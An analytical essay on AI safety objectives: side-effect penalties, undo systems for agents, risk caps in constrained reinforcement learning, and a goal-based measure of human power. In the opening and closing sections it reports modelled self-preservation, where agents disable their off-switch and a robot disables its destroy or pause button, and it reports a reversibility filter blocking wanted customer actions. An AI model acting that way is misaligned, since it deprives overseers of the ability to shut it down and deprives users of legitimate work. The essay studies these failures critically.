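*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for each action only once, so it has no reason to put the vase back. In the panel example, though, the assistant is never penalized. Unlocking the cover removes nothing at that moment, and when she later presses the button, she would have pressed it even if the assistant had done nothing in that step.

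The remedy is to predict what will happen after each action if the assistant then stays idle. Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an agent that can disable its own off-switch. At their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 if the comparison covers a single step, and 250 if it takes into account the shutdown that the agent prevented. Krakovna and colleagues average reachability over the whole predicted future, with each later step counting γ times as much. If the person presses the button with probability e per step, unlocking it reduces the average reachability of each ordinary state by

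γe/(1 − γ(1 − e))

With γ = 0.99 and e = 1 in 1,000, this is 9%. Eight of nine states are affected, so the assistant receives a penalty of 0.08β when it unlocks the cover.

| Baseline | Assistant unlocks the button | She presses it | She presses a button she always had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| Inaction | 0 | 8/9 | 0 |
| Stepwise, no prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise, with prediction | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

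The version in the last row is probably the best of these for an assistant. The assistant is penalized for a risk when it creates that risk, and it has no reason to interfere with what people could already do. This version also fixes two of the worst failures of the plain empowerment objective. Under that objective, an assistant would unlock the sprinkler switch, or give a fatal button to someone with only one possible outcome, however likely someone was to use it. With the penalty, at a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 1,600 bits, the assistant refuses in both cases if the probability of use is above about 1 in 800 per step. For someone with eight ordinary outcomes, the same weight lowers the highest acceptable probability from 1 in 1,750 to about 1 in 10,000.

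These figures depend on the assistant predicting her behavior correctly. If she becomes more careless after the assistant has unlocked the button's cover, this penalty gives it no reason to lock the cover again, because leaving the cover unlocked counts as doing nothing.

The definition of doing nothing can also cause problems. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so it is not penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

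### Penalizing gains as well as losses

Turner and colleagues' own penalty, attainable utility preservation, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each goal, in either direction. The denominator puts this change on a common scale, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The auxiliary goals can be random. In small grid games, the method avoided both trapping a crate in a corner and bumping into a human, and as few as five random goals were enough. This seems to work because an action that ruins one goal usually affects many others.

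In the original method, the goals measure what the agent itself can achieve, which is a poor fit for human empowerment. Heitzig and Potham make the same criticism of relative reachability. Suppose the assistant can already open the cover and press the demolition button itself. Giving the person access then barely changes what the assistant can achieve, so the penalty is close to zero. The penalty could discourage the assistant from doing something that directly kills her, because her death would affect many of the random goals, but it may not account for the assistant giving her the means to kill herself.

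Suppose the designer instead computes the penalty for the person, with one goal for each outcome, worth 1 if she can reach it and 0 if she can't. Unlocking the ninth outcome changes one goal from 0 to 1, and the other eight add up to 8, so the penalty is λ/8. The assistant refuses to unlock the cover if λ is above about 1.36 bits. The calculation is the same if the ninth button opens the library, so the assistant would refuse to unlock that too.

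The same problem arises for any number of new options. Adding m outcomes to N existing ones gains log₂(1 + m/N) bits and incurs a penalty of λm/N. Since log₂(1 + x) is never more than about 1.44x, a λ above 1.44 bits stops an assistant that looks one step ahead from adding any options. With a smaller λ, the assistant prefers small additions to large ones but still can't tell good options from bad ones. At λ = 0.5, it would add the demolition button to a working panel but wouldn't unlock all eight settings for someone who had only one, because the penalty of 3.5 bits would exceed the gain of 3.

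Turner and colleagues had a good reason to penalize gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. An agent that will soon be shut down can do more if it prevents the shutdown, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage that. In their off-switch game, agents disabled the switch when their penalty was relative reachability or a version of attainable utility that counted only losses. This reason mostly doesn't apply when the penalty measures the person's abilities instead, because disabling the switch takes an option away from her. Counting only losses therefore seems better for an empowering assistant.

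*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a penalty based on other people's prospects. The agent has a probability distribution over value functions V, which estimate how well things will go for others after the agent has finished. One version of its reward includes the average of min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state and s′ the final one. The agent loses reward if others end up worse off, but gains nothing by making them better off.

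These value functions can reflect how people actually behave. If they include the chance that she presses the demolition button by mistake, the agent receives a penalty for unlocking it. The agent receives no penalty when the sushi is eaten if the human wanted to eat it, even though the baseline is the starting state. The method handles both cases better than counting states does, but only because someone has supplied estimates of what people value.

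The weight is still hard to set for all these penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts it automatically, raising it after each observed failure. This works for frequent small errors but comes too late for a fatal one.

### Learning which actions are irreversible

Computing reachability exactly means checking every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimated reversibility from experience by training a neural network to predict which of two moments in an agent's history came first. If the network does no better than chance, the agent probably moves back and forth between the two states. When it can predict the order with near certainty, the agent probably can't return from the later state to the earlier one.

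They used this estimate both as a penalty and as a filter that rejects any action below a chosen level of reversibility. In a game where walking on grass spoils it permanently, an agent with the filter learned to reach its goal more slowly but never spoiled any grass, even during training. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, an agent with the penalty learned to solve all 1,000 test levels. Its estimates were accurate even though undoing a push can take 17 moves.

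The weakness is that the network learns what agents usually do, which may differ from what is possible. If everyone in the training data walks through a building from the entrance to the exit, the network may treat walking back as impossible. And if nobody in the data presses the demolition button, the network has no examples showing that demolition can't be undone.

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, replaced the network with a running estimate of how often the agent returns to a state within a fixed number of steps. They also added a rollback, which puts the agent back in its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a game where the agent walks along a cliff, these changes reduced falls by more than 99.8%, mostly because of the rollback. But the rollback works by resetting the simulation, so it couldn't undo a real person's fall.

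### Undo for AI agents

Software can often provide a real rollback, and several projects have built one for AI agents. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows, which it can always roll back by shortening its context, from its changes to the outside world, which it can only partly undo. *ChronoMem* (2026) restores an agent's long-term memory to an earlier version and leaves the application to handle outside effects. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a tool for returning to an earlier state while keeping a lesson about what went wrong.

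According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an action can be fully undone only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent undoing the action has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Leaking a document fails the last condition even if the agent deletes it a second later.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labeled 115 irreversible. That count is rough because the labels are drafts. When the paper's second author reviewed a sample of 148 cases with AI help, the new rating matched the draft in only 75 and was more cautious in 67. Their experiments are more informative. Restoring a file from a saved copy brought back the original text but erased edits that a colleague had made in the meantime. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved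 text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. They conclude that having an undo command isn't enough to justify letting an agent act alone.

Systems differ in how they treat actions with no known way to reverse them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs an agent's actions and reverses them after a failure, but if it finds no way to reverse an action, it treats the action as having had no side effects. Waghmare and Sufi classify an unknown tool as irreversible unless trusted information about it supports a lower rating. Their default is safer, because the actions that nobody knows how to reverse include the most dangerous ones.

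Avoiding irreversible actions can make an agent less useful, however. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that blocks an agent's action unless it can find a sufficiently reliable sequence of steps to undo it. The tests used six AI models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four weaker models did better on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, the scores of the two strongest models fell from 0.455 to 0.213 and from 0.383 to 0.173. These drops of more than half suggest that the system blocked many actions that customers wanted, although task scores don't measure how much harm it prevented.

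An undo function can reduce this conflict, and both a reversibility term and patient empowerment maximization favor building one. Suppose a command would erase everything a person works with and leave her with no options. She has eight other options and runs the command by mistake once in 1,000 steps on average. At a discount factor of 0.99, her discounted empowerment totals 300 bits without the command and 288 with it, so the assistant withholds it. If an undo function always restores her work immediately, the total with the command rises to 317 bits, which gives the assistant a reason to build the function. The reversibility term also falls to almost nothing because every state remains reachable.

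A less reliable undo function would also change the assistant's decision. By the same calculation, which only adds up empowerment, the assistant would hand over the command once the undo function worked 43% of the time. At that reliability, the person would permanently lose everything in more than half of her accidents. An undo function makes each mistake less harmful, but it also leads the assistant to provide more dangerous tools. If the assistant overestimates how well the function works, which Waghmare and Sufi's experiments suggest is easy to do, the person may be worse off than if the assistant had never built it.

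### Choices that people want to be final

Alexey Grigorev approved the deletion of his course data, but Amazon's hidden copy saved it. Someone who deletes a private diary, or the records of people she has promised to protect, would be horrified to learn of such a copy. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that irreversibility can be good because it can remove a risk permanently. But both empowerment and the reversibility term favor keeping the copy, since it leaves more states reachable.

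Krakovna and colleagues considered irreversible actions that people want. For example, an agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so they penalized irreversible actions instead of banning them, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. This works when the designer has specified the task. A pure human-empowerment objective includes no reward for making the omelette or deleting the diary, so the penalty only makes the assistant less likely to help.

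The baseline determines what form this reluctance takes. With a starting-state baseline, the assistant has a reason to stop her from deleting the diary herself. With the stepwise baseline, it leaves her alone but incurs a penalty if it deletes the diary for her or gives her a tool for doing so. The more likely she is to use the tool, the larger the penalty.

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot, which values people's ability to attain their goals, to make binding commitments about its future behavior, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. A penalty for irreversible change could discourage even these commitments, since a binding commitment makes some later states unreachable.

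A time limit on undo would be a sensible compromise. A deleted diary, for example, could remain recoverable for 30 days and then disappear. This would let people reverse most slips and still allow a considered decision to become final. Waghmare and Sufi's records already have a field for such a period. But the assistant would have no reason of its own to let the period end, because keeping the copy always preserves more options than destroying it, so the designer would have to impose the deadline as a rule.

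## Capping the risk instead of pricing it

A reversibility term penalizes harm, but the assistant will still accept harm that brings enough empowerment. The alternative is a safety constraint, a limit that the assistant must respect no matter how much breaking it would increase the objective. For example, a designer could let the assistant raise a person's empowerment by any amount, provided that the probability of a catastrophe stays at or below 0.5%.

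The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the assistant observes the state of the world and acts, which affects the next state. Each step brings a reward, in this case the person's empowerment, and a cost. Suppose the cost is 1 at the step when a catastrophe happens and 0 at all others. If a catastrophe can happen only once, the expected total cost equals its probability. With V for the expected total empowerment, p for the probability of catastrophe and B for the cap, the problem is

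maximize V subject to p ≤ B

The costs have to be added up without discounting. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) discounts costs in the same way as rewards. At a discount factor of 0.99, a catastrophe 460 steps away would count about a hundredth as much as an immediate one, so an assistant could meet the cap by postponing the catastrophe.

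### Spending the whole allowance

Suppose the assistant can hand over three tools, each of which adds some empowerment and some risk that the building collapses or burns down:

| Lever | Empowerment added | Risk added | Bits per percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw | 1 bit | 0.1% | 10 |
| Crane | 2 bits | 0.4% | 5 |
| Blowtorch | 0.2 bits | 0.02% | 10 |

If the gains and the risks add up, all three tools give 3.2 bits at a risk of 0.52%, which is just over the cap. The best set within the cap is the saw and the crane, with 3 bits at exactly 0.5%. The saw and the blowtorch would carry less than a quarter of that risk, but they give only 1.2 bits, and the objective doesn't reward reducing the risk any further once it is within the cap.

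Training methods usually enforce a cap by turning it back into a price. The assistant maximizes

V − λ(p − B)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the number of bits it gives up per unit of risk avoided. The training procedure adjusts λ as it goes. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the multiplier rises when the system exceeds the limit and falls once the system is safe, so that reward takes priority again. A trained system therefore also drifts toward the cap.

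In the example, the assistant hands over all three tools if the price is below 5 bits per percentage point, the saw and the blowtorch if it is between 5 and 10, and nothing if it is above 10. No price makes it choose exactly the saw and the crane. But at a price of 5 it is indifferent about the crane, so it could hand over the saw and the blowtorch, and add the crane with 95% probability. That gives 3.1 bits on average at a risk of exactly 0.5%, which is better than any fixed set of tools that complies with the cap. Lowering the cap by a tenth of a percentage point would reduce the crane's probability to 70% and lower the average by half a bit, as the price of 5 implies.

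*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves a general version of this result. For a broad class of policies, the best an assistant can do under a cap on risk equals the best it can do with a suitable penalty on risk. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample showing that this equivalence can fail when the assistant is unsure how the world works and has to meet the cap under a range of possible models.

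Even where the two are equivalent, a cap is easier to set. At a fixed price of 8 bits per percentage point, an assistant that found a hundred tools like the saw would hand over all of them, for a total risk of about 10%. Under the cap it would stop at five. A sensible price also varies a lot between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed prices in five simulated environments. The highest tested price at which agents kept more than 75% of the reward they earned without a price on risk was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

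The designer has to specify the time period and the number of assistants that the cap covers. If the cap allows a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each day and an assistant uses all of it every day, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is 84%. If a thousand assistants each have their own 0.5% allowance and use all of it, they will cause about five catastrophes on average.

A cap also gives the assistant a reason to add safeguards such as confirmation steps, which would only lower its score if it were rewarded for channel capacity alone. If a safeguard halved the crane's risk, all three tools would fit under the cap, with a total risk of 0.32%. But the total falls only because the assistant has no more tools to offer. If it had more, the safeguard would let it offer those too, and the risk would return to 0.5%.

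### Where to put the limit

The cap's effect depends on which events count toward it. If only catastrophes that the assistant directly causes count, the assistant can still give a person a crane or the demolition button, because handing over either one doesn't itself knock anything down. The cap would stop the assistant from pressing the button itself, but an assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment has little reason to do that anyway.

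The designer could instead limit joint outcomes, which include what the person does next. This requires a model of her behavior. If she presses an available demolition button with probability e at each step, the chance that she presses it within n steps is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. To keep this chance below 0.5% over 100 steps, e must be below about 1 in 20,000, however many other options she has. People with few options therefore get the same protection as everyone else, which is probably the best argument for limiting joint outcomes.

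But confirming such a low rate by watching her would take about 164 years of daily use without a press, so the assistant has to rely on a model of her behavior. An optimistic model lets it hand over more levers. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking," particularly about human behavior. Designers could reduce this danger by training the behavior model separately and rewarding it only for accuracy.

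A limit on joint outcomes can also make the assistant intrusive. If a person already has a 0.6% chance of a fatal fall on her own stairs, the assistant must restrict her use of them to comply with a 0.5% cap. Capping only the risk the assistant adds, compared with doing nothing, avoids this.

An assistant can withhold a fixed list of options without estimating any probabilities. It might never provide explosives, for example, however useful they would be and however careful the person is. But somebody has to judge which options belong on the list, and the objective was meant to avoid that kind of judgment. Heitzig and Potham similarly say that the list of fundamental human capabilities some approaches require is difficult to compile. A list of forbidden options can be shorter, since it only has to cover the worst ones, but it will probably have gaps. An assistant that can't provide explosives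 might still provide the ingredients one at a time.

A limit on joint outcomes also requires some of this judgment, because somebody has to define a catastrophe and decide, for example, whether losing the archive counts as one. It seems sensible to use a short list for levers whose risk nobody can estimate and a cap for the rest.

### Small errors at the cap

If the estimated risk is far below the cap, a small error doesn't matter. But if an assistant takes as much risk as the cap allows, any underestimate puts it over the cap. For example, if the crane's real risk is 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the saw and the crane together carry a 0.6% risk instead of 0.5%.

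Errors of this size are hard to avoid when estimating the risk of rare events. Suppose 5,000 people have used the blowtorch without an accident. A record like this would occur 37% of the time even if the true risk were 0.02%. An assistant that concluded from it that the risk was zero would hand over all three tools.

Choosing among many plans makes the problem much worse. Suppose the assistant tests each plan in 200 simulations and accepts it if no more than one ends in catastrophe. A plan with a true risk of 1%, twice the cap, passes this test 40% of the time. If the assistant tests 20 such plans, at least one will almost certainly pass. An assistant that searches for the most empowering plan under the cap will therefore tend to find plans whose risk it has underestimated.

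Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in language models with a safety margin and a separate test. They train the model under a stricter limit than the real one:

average harm + K × standard deviation of harm ≤ limit

The factor K depends on the amount of data and the confidence required. The procedure then tests the finished model on data not used in training. If the test doesn't give enough confidence that average harm is within the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, it never returned an unsafe model. The experiments also included one model trained at each of five limits. All five were safe, while an earlier method without the margin failed at the two strictest limits.

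This is a good design, but it would need changes to work for catastrophes. The main version of the test calculates its margin from the variation in the test data. If a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a test set of 4,000 examples will contain none about two-thirds of the time. The measured harm and its variation are then zero, so the margin is zero too. Chittepu and colleagues also mention an alternative based on Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this problem. But with 4,000 examples and 90% confidence, it can't certify that the risk is below about 1.7%, even if no catastrophe occurs in the test. Both versions also assume that people's requests stay the same after training, but an assistant that gives people new options will change what they do.

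Other researchers estimate rare events by extrapolating from less extreme ones. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, fit a statistical curve to the worst losses observed in a financial task. Systems trained this way lost less in extreme scenarios than systems trained on the raw observations. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models to make forecasts of their worst behavior more accurate. It uses a score for how close a model comes to failure on each task. This predictability seems especially useful for an assistant operating at its risk cap. But extrapolation needs data from near misses, and there are none if the person has never touched the demolition button.

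### What caps achieve in practice

Capping risk has had mixed results in recent experiments with simulated robots. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) evaluated five standard methods for enforcing a cap, set at an average of 25 safety violations per episode of up to 1,000 steps. In one navigation task, three methods earned rewards of about 25 but averaged 47 to 52 violations, around twice the cap. Another method met the cap, averaging 19 violations, but earned a reward of only 2.9.

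Some episodes were also much worse than the average. Across three navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the cap. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, 90 episodes have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100. The average is 10, well within the cap of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times as high as the cap. This matters when harms vary in size, as when one accident injures a single person and another injures hundreds. It makes no difference for a single all-or-nothing catastrophe, because capping the average cost also caps the catastrophe's probability.

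They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on the navigation tasks, but rewards collapsed before the worst episodes came within the cap. Their own method did much better on running tasks with a speed limit. On three of the four running tasks, it kept the worst tenth of episodes within the cap in every training run. They suggest that the difference depends on how often a robot can be both safe and successful. With their method, at least 99.5% of episodes in two of the running tasks were safe and still earned high rewards. In one navigation task, only 7% were both safe and successful.

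The same distinction probably applies to human empowerment. A cap can remove the risk from an exposed socket by having the assistant cover it, which barely limits what a person can do. But a cutting machine is dangerous because it cuts things, so a strict cap may force the assistant to withhold it.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results after changing how the multiplier responds so that it no longer jumps between extremes. The system met its average cost limit in all six settings tested, and in several it earned more reward than a human baseline at a lower cost. But these limits apply to average cost, and agents may break them while still learning. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) found that the traditional method makes costs swing above and below the limit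 during training. In the example with the three tools, a price that drifts from just above 5 to just below it raises the risk from 0.12% to 0.52%. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises against treating these methods as a hard safety filter.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's whole distribution of harm with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model would be no more harmful at any point in the distribution, including the worst cases. In the paper's tests, this method made the model less harmful and kept it about as helpful. But the training constraint adds up only the points where the new model is less harmful, so a model could satisfy it by improving many ordinary answers while making the worst ones worse.

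### Human power as the constraint

Heitzig and Potham also mention reversing the arrangement, so that the AI pursues some other goal under a constraint that protects human power. For example, the AI could help its user with a task, provided that long-term human power never decreases or never falls below its starting level.

The constraint removes much of the incentive to give people dangerous options, because an assistant that already meets it gains nothing from adding more. The incentive returns when the task reduces someone's power, since the assistant can then make up for a lost option by providing a new one. That new option might be a button that demolishes something. Heitzig and Potham require the set of possible goals to cover every state of the world, so their measure also counts reaching a ruined state as a goal.

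A constraint based on a person's starting level of power also lets the assistant take away any gains above that level. If it has raised the person's power from 3 bits to 5, it can remove those 2 bits whenever that helps with its task. A rule that power must never decrease prevents this but is harder to satisfy.

Heitzig and Potham also give a more precise rule. An action is permissible only if expected long-term human power afterwards is at least as good as if today's level lasted forever. Take one person with power P, and an action that has a probability q of leaving her with no power for good and otherwise raises her power permanently to P′. With their inequality-aversion parameter for people set to 1, the rule becomes

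q + (1 − q) × 2^(−ηP′) ≤ 2^(−ηP)

where a larger η gives more weight to periods of low power. If the action would raise her power from 3 bits to 4, the rule permits a 6.7% chance of losing everything at η = 1, and a 1.2% chance at η = 2. Few people would accept either risk in exchange for twice as many options, so this constraint doesn't replace a cap on catastrophe.

Heitzig and Potham warn that a constraint on human power might be infeasible, meaning no available action satisfies it. Suppose a person is about to lose some power through illness and the assistant can't prevent it. Every action, including doing nothing, then breaks a rule against any decrease in her power. The designer could have the assistant choose whichever action breaks the rule least, or compare her power with what it would have been if the assistant had done nothing. With that comparison, doing nothing is always permissible,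 even when the assistant could easily have helped her.

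## Measures of power that allow for human mistakes

Caps on risk, reversibility terms and confirmation steps work better when the assistant can predict what a person will do, including their mistakes. Channel capacity doesn't include such a prediction, so a designer has to add one separately. Heitzig and Potham include it in their measure of power.

### From goals to bits

In this framework, a goal is a set of states of the world. For example, the goal "the archive is intact" is the set of all states in which the records survive, and the person attains it once the world enters any of those states. The assistant predicts how the person would behave if she had each goal in a long list of possible goals, without guessing which one she actually has.

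From this it calculates her goal-attainment capability C for each goal, which is the discounted probability that she reaches it. C is 1 if the current state already satisfies the goal and 0 if the world has ended without it. Otherwise

C(now) = γ × expected C(one step later)

where γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a goal that she is certain to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90. The expectation depends on her actual behavior, on what other people do and on the assistant's own plans. If she presses the wrong button one time in ten, her C falls accordingly.

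The last step combines all the goals into her individual power:

I = log₂ Σ Cᶻ

If she can reach k goals with certainty and no others, I is log₂ k, as with empowerment. The exponent z matters when her control is unreliable. For example, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2. A choice between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible outcomes, gives four goals with a C of ½ each, so the sum is 4 × (½)ᶻ. At z = 1 this is also 2, so both choices score 1 bit. At z = 2 it is 1, so the coin tosses score 0 bits, while the certain outcomes still score 1 bit.

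Heitzig and Potham require z to be above 1 so that power rises when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. They suggest z = 2, which makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs scores log₂ k, and someone who faces k equally likely outcomes with no influence over them scores −log₂ k. But unlikely goals then count for very little. A hundred goals, each with a 10% chance of being reached, are worth only as much as one certain goal. This disadvantages a patient whose main hope is an experimental treatment.

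On the control panel with three switches and eight results, the measure behaves quite differently from channel capacity. These figures use z = 2, treat each result as a goal and ignore the delay of one step:

| Panel | Channel capacity | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|
| All switches work | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The fan switch has a loose contact | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Someone has rewired the switches in an order she doesn't know | 3 bits | −3 bits |
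| The switches do nothing and the result is random | 0 bits | −3 bits |

The third row is an improvement because the goal-based measure accounts for her having only a 1 in 8 chance of getting what she wants. For the same reason, it would give a very low score to the box that encrypts a person's keystrokes.

Heitzig and Potham also prove a relationship between the two measures for a single choice by a person who makes no mistakes. At z = 1, goal-based power is at least as large as channel capacity. At higher values of z, it is at least

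max [I(A;S′) − (z − 1) H(S′|A)]

which is capacity with a penalty for whatever her action leaves to chance. For the loose contact, this is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, exactly the score in the table. The relationship breaks down once the model includes her mistakes, since capacity ignores them.

When the controls are reliable and she never makes mistakes, both measures give log₂ N, and the demolition button adds its usual 0.17 bits for someone with eight results. This follows from the paper's neutrality axiom, which says that power depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on what they are. The no-choice axiom of Pattanaik and Xu had much the same effect. The list of goals must also cover every possible state, so it always includes ruins. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list can distort the score if it divides some goals into many more variants than others. A designer who lists a thousand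 kinds of ruin separately makes demolition look very empowering, just as with plain option counting.

### How many options to offer

Accounting for mistakes does limit how many options an assistant offers. Suppose it can give a person any number k of options, each of which fulfills a different goal. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of an option is proportional to eᵇ if it fulfills her goal and to 1 if it doesn't. Here b measures her rationality. At b = 0 she picks at random, and at b = 3 she is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. Her capability for each goal is then

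C = eᵇ / (eᵇ + k − 1)

and her power is log₂(k × Cᶻ). More options add goals but lower her chance of finding the right one. The best number is

k = (eᵇ − 1)/(z − 1)

For b = 3 and z = 2 this gives about 19.

| Options | Chance of getting what she wants | Goal-based power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2 bits |
| 8 | 74% | 2.14 bits | 3 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
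| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 2% | −1.36 bits | 9.97 bits |

Channel capacity keeps rising as options are added, so an assistant that maximizes it would never stop adding them. With b = 3 and z = 2, the goal-based assistant stops at 19 options, which is more sensible, but the human then gets what she wants only slightly more than half the time. At the best menu size, her chance of success is always a little above 1 − 1/z, whatever the value of b, so it is about 50% when z = 2. Raising z to 3 cuts the menu to nine or ten options and raises her chance to about 70%.

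This is a high error rate if one of the options is demolition. With eight ordinary options and b = 3, adding the demolition button raises her power by 0.065 bits instead of 0.17. The assistant still adds it, although in the model she presses it by mistake in about 1 of every 28 choices. The calculation covers only one choice, so it leaves out everything she would lose afterwards.

The limit also applies only to a single menu. Suppose the assistant offers 19 categories with 19 options each. With 361 options, her power doubles to 4.8 bits, minus a small discount for the extra step, but her chance of getting the one she wants falls to 28%. Each further level adds 2.4 bits and nearly halves that chance. The assistant could reduce her errors by letting her go back or asking her to confirm, and the measure gives it some reason to do so. But z = 2 seems too low when a wrong choice would be serious.

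### The means of self-harm

A wrong choice carries a larger penalty when the assistant also values the person's power at later steps. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham claim "without formal analysis" that such an assistant would give a person the means of self-harm only if it expected the person not to use them. The main text of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* doesn't quantify this either, but the supplement works through one example.

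In the example, the assistant can give a person a pill that puts her into a permanent coma. Awake, she can reach x goals. Having the pill adds v, a number just below 1 if the pill works reliably. In a coma she can attain only one goal, staying alive. The assistant expects her to take the pill with probability p at each step, and its reward at each step is −1 divided by the number of goals within her reach. Its condition for handing over the pill simplifies to

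p < ((1 − γ)/γ) × v/((x + v)(x − 1))

With x = 100 and γ = 0.99, p must be below about one in a million. The reward makes the assistant much more careful than a simple sum of her empowerment would, because it drops sharply if she loses nearly all her power but rises only slightly if she gains an extra goal when she already has many.

| Other goals within reach | Limit on p, summing empowerment | Limit on p in the coma example |
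|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | Any |
| 2 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 300 |
| 8 | 1 in 1,750 | 1 in 6,200 |
| 100 | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 990,000 |

So the people with the least power are again the least protected. The claim holds up well for people with many options, but it is weak for someone with two and fails for someone with one, whose score can't get any worse. (The supplement assumes that x is above 1.)

The result depends on how p is chosen, and the supplement simply assumes a value. Elsewhere in the 2025 version, the assistant treats all goals on its list as equally likely at every step, on the grounds that people may change their minds at any time. It would then expect someone with eight ordinary goals to want to be in a coma one step in nine, so it would never give her the pill. That is the right decision for a bad reason, and the same assumption would rule out most useful tools. For example, if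 a machine increased her ordinary goals from 8 to 16 but could also kill her, the assistant would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 1,300 per step, but it would expect her to want the fatal use one step in 17.

A designer therefore has to tell the assistant roughly how often people want each thing. Heitzig and Potham mention a version that weights the goals by how likely they are and updates the weights as the assistant learns, which they describe as a middle ground between their approach and assistance games. Any practical version would probably work this way, although it would give up some of the independence from human goals that motivated the measure.

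### Why the off switch looks like a dangerous lever

The same calculation applies when a person might destroy the robot itself. In Heitzig and Potham's model of the pause and destroy buttons, the person can reach y goals while the robot is active and only x without it. Each working button adds a goal. She wants the robot paused with probability p at each step and would destroy it with probability q. A pause lasts only as long as she wants, but destruction is permanent.

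Their numerical example has y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99. A working pause button increases her goals by about 1%, and each step with the robot paused costs her about 10% of them. The robot therefore leaves the button working if she wants it paused less than about one step in 11. Destroying the robot costs her the same 10% at every later step, so the limit on q is roughly a hundred times stricter. The limits become stricter still when she depends more on the robot:

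| Goals without the robot, out of 100 with it | Pause button works if p is below | Destroy button works if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 50 | 1 in 97 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 810 | 1 in 85,000 |

(The last column assumes that she wants the robot paused one step in 1,000. The 2026 paper describes x and y as bits, but the formula in its proof fits counts of goals. If they were bits, the robot would multiply her goals by about a thousand, and the paper's general equations would have it disable the pause button at any p above roughly 1 in 1,000.)

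Their general conclusion, that the robot will usually disable only the destroy button, is right for a robot that adds a little to what people can do. But a robot that doubles the number of goals she can reach already disables the pause button if she wants it paused more than 1% of the time. The 2025 supplement gives a more reassuring result. With p and q at 1%, the robot disables both buttons only if she could reach no more than about one goal without the robot. Under the equations in the 2026 paper, which the table uses, that limit is about 49 goals. The case of large gains matters most because a highly capable assistant may well more than double what people can do.

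The robot treats an off switch like a coma pill, because each is a small option that the human might use and that would permanently reduce her power. It therefore resists being switched off for the same reason that it protects her from the pill. In the model, her chance of pressing the switch doesn't depend on how well the robot is working, so the model leaves out the main reason for having an off switch.

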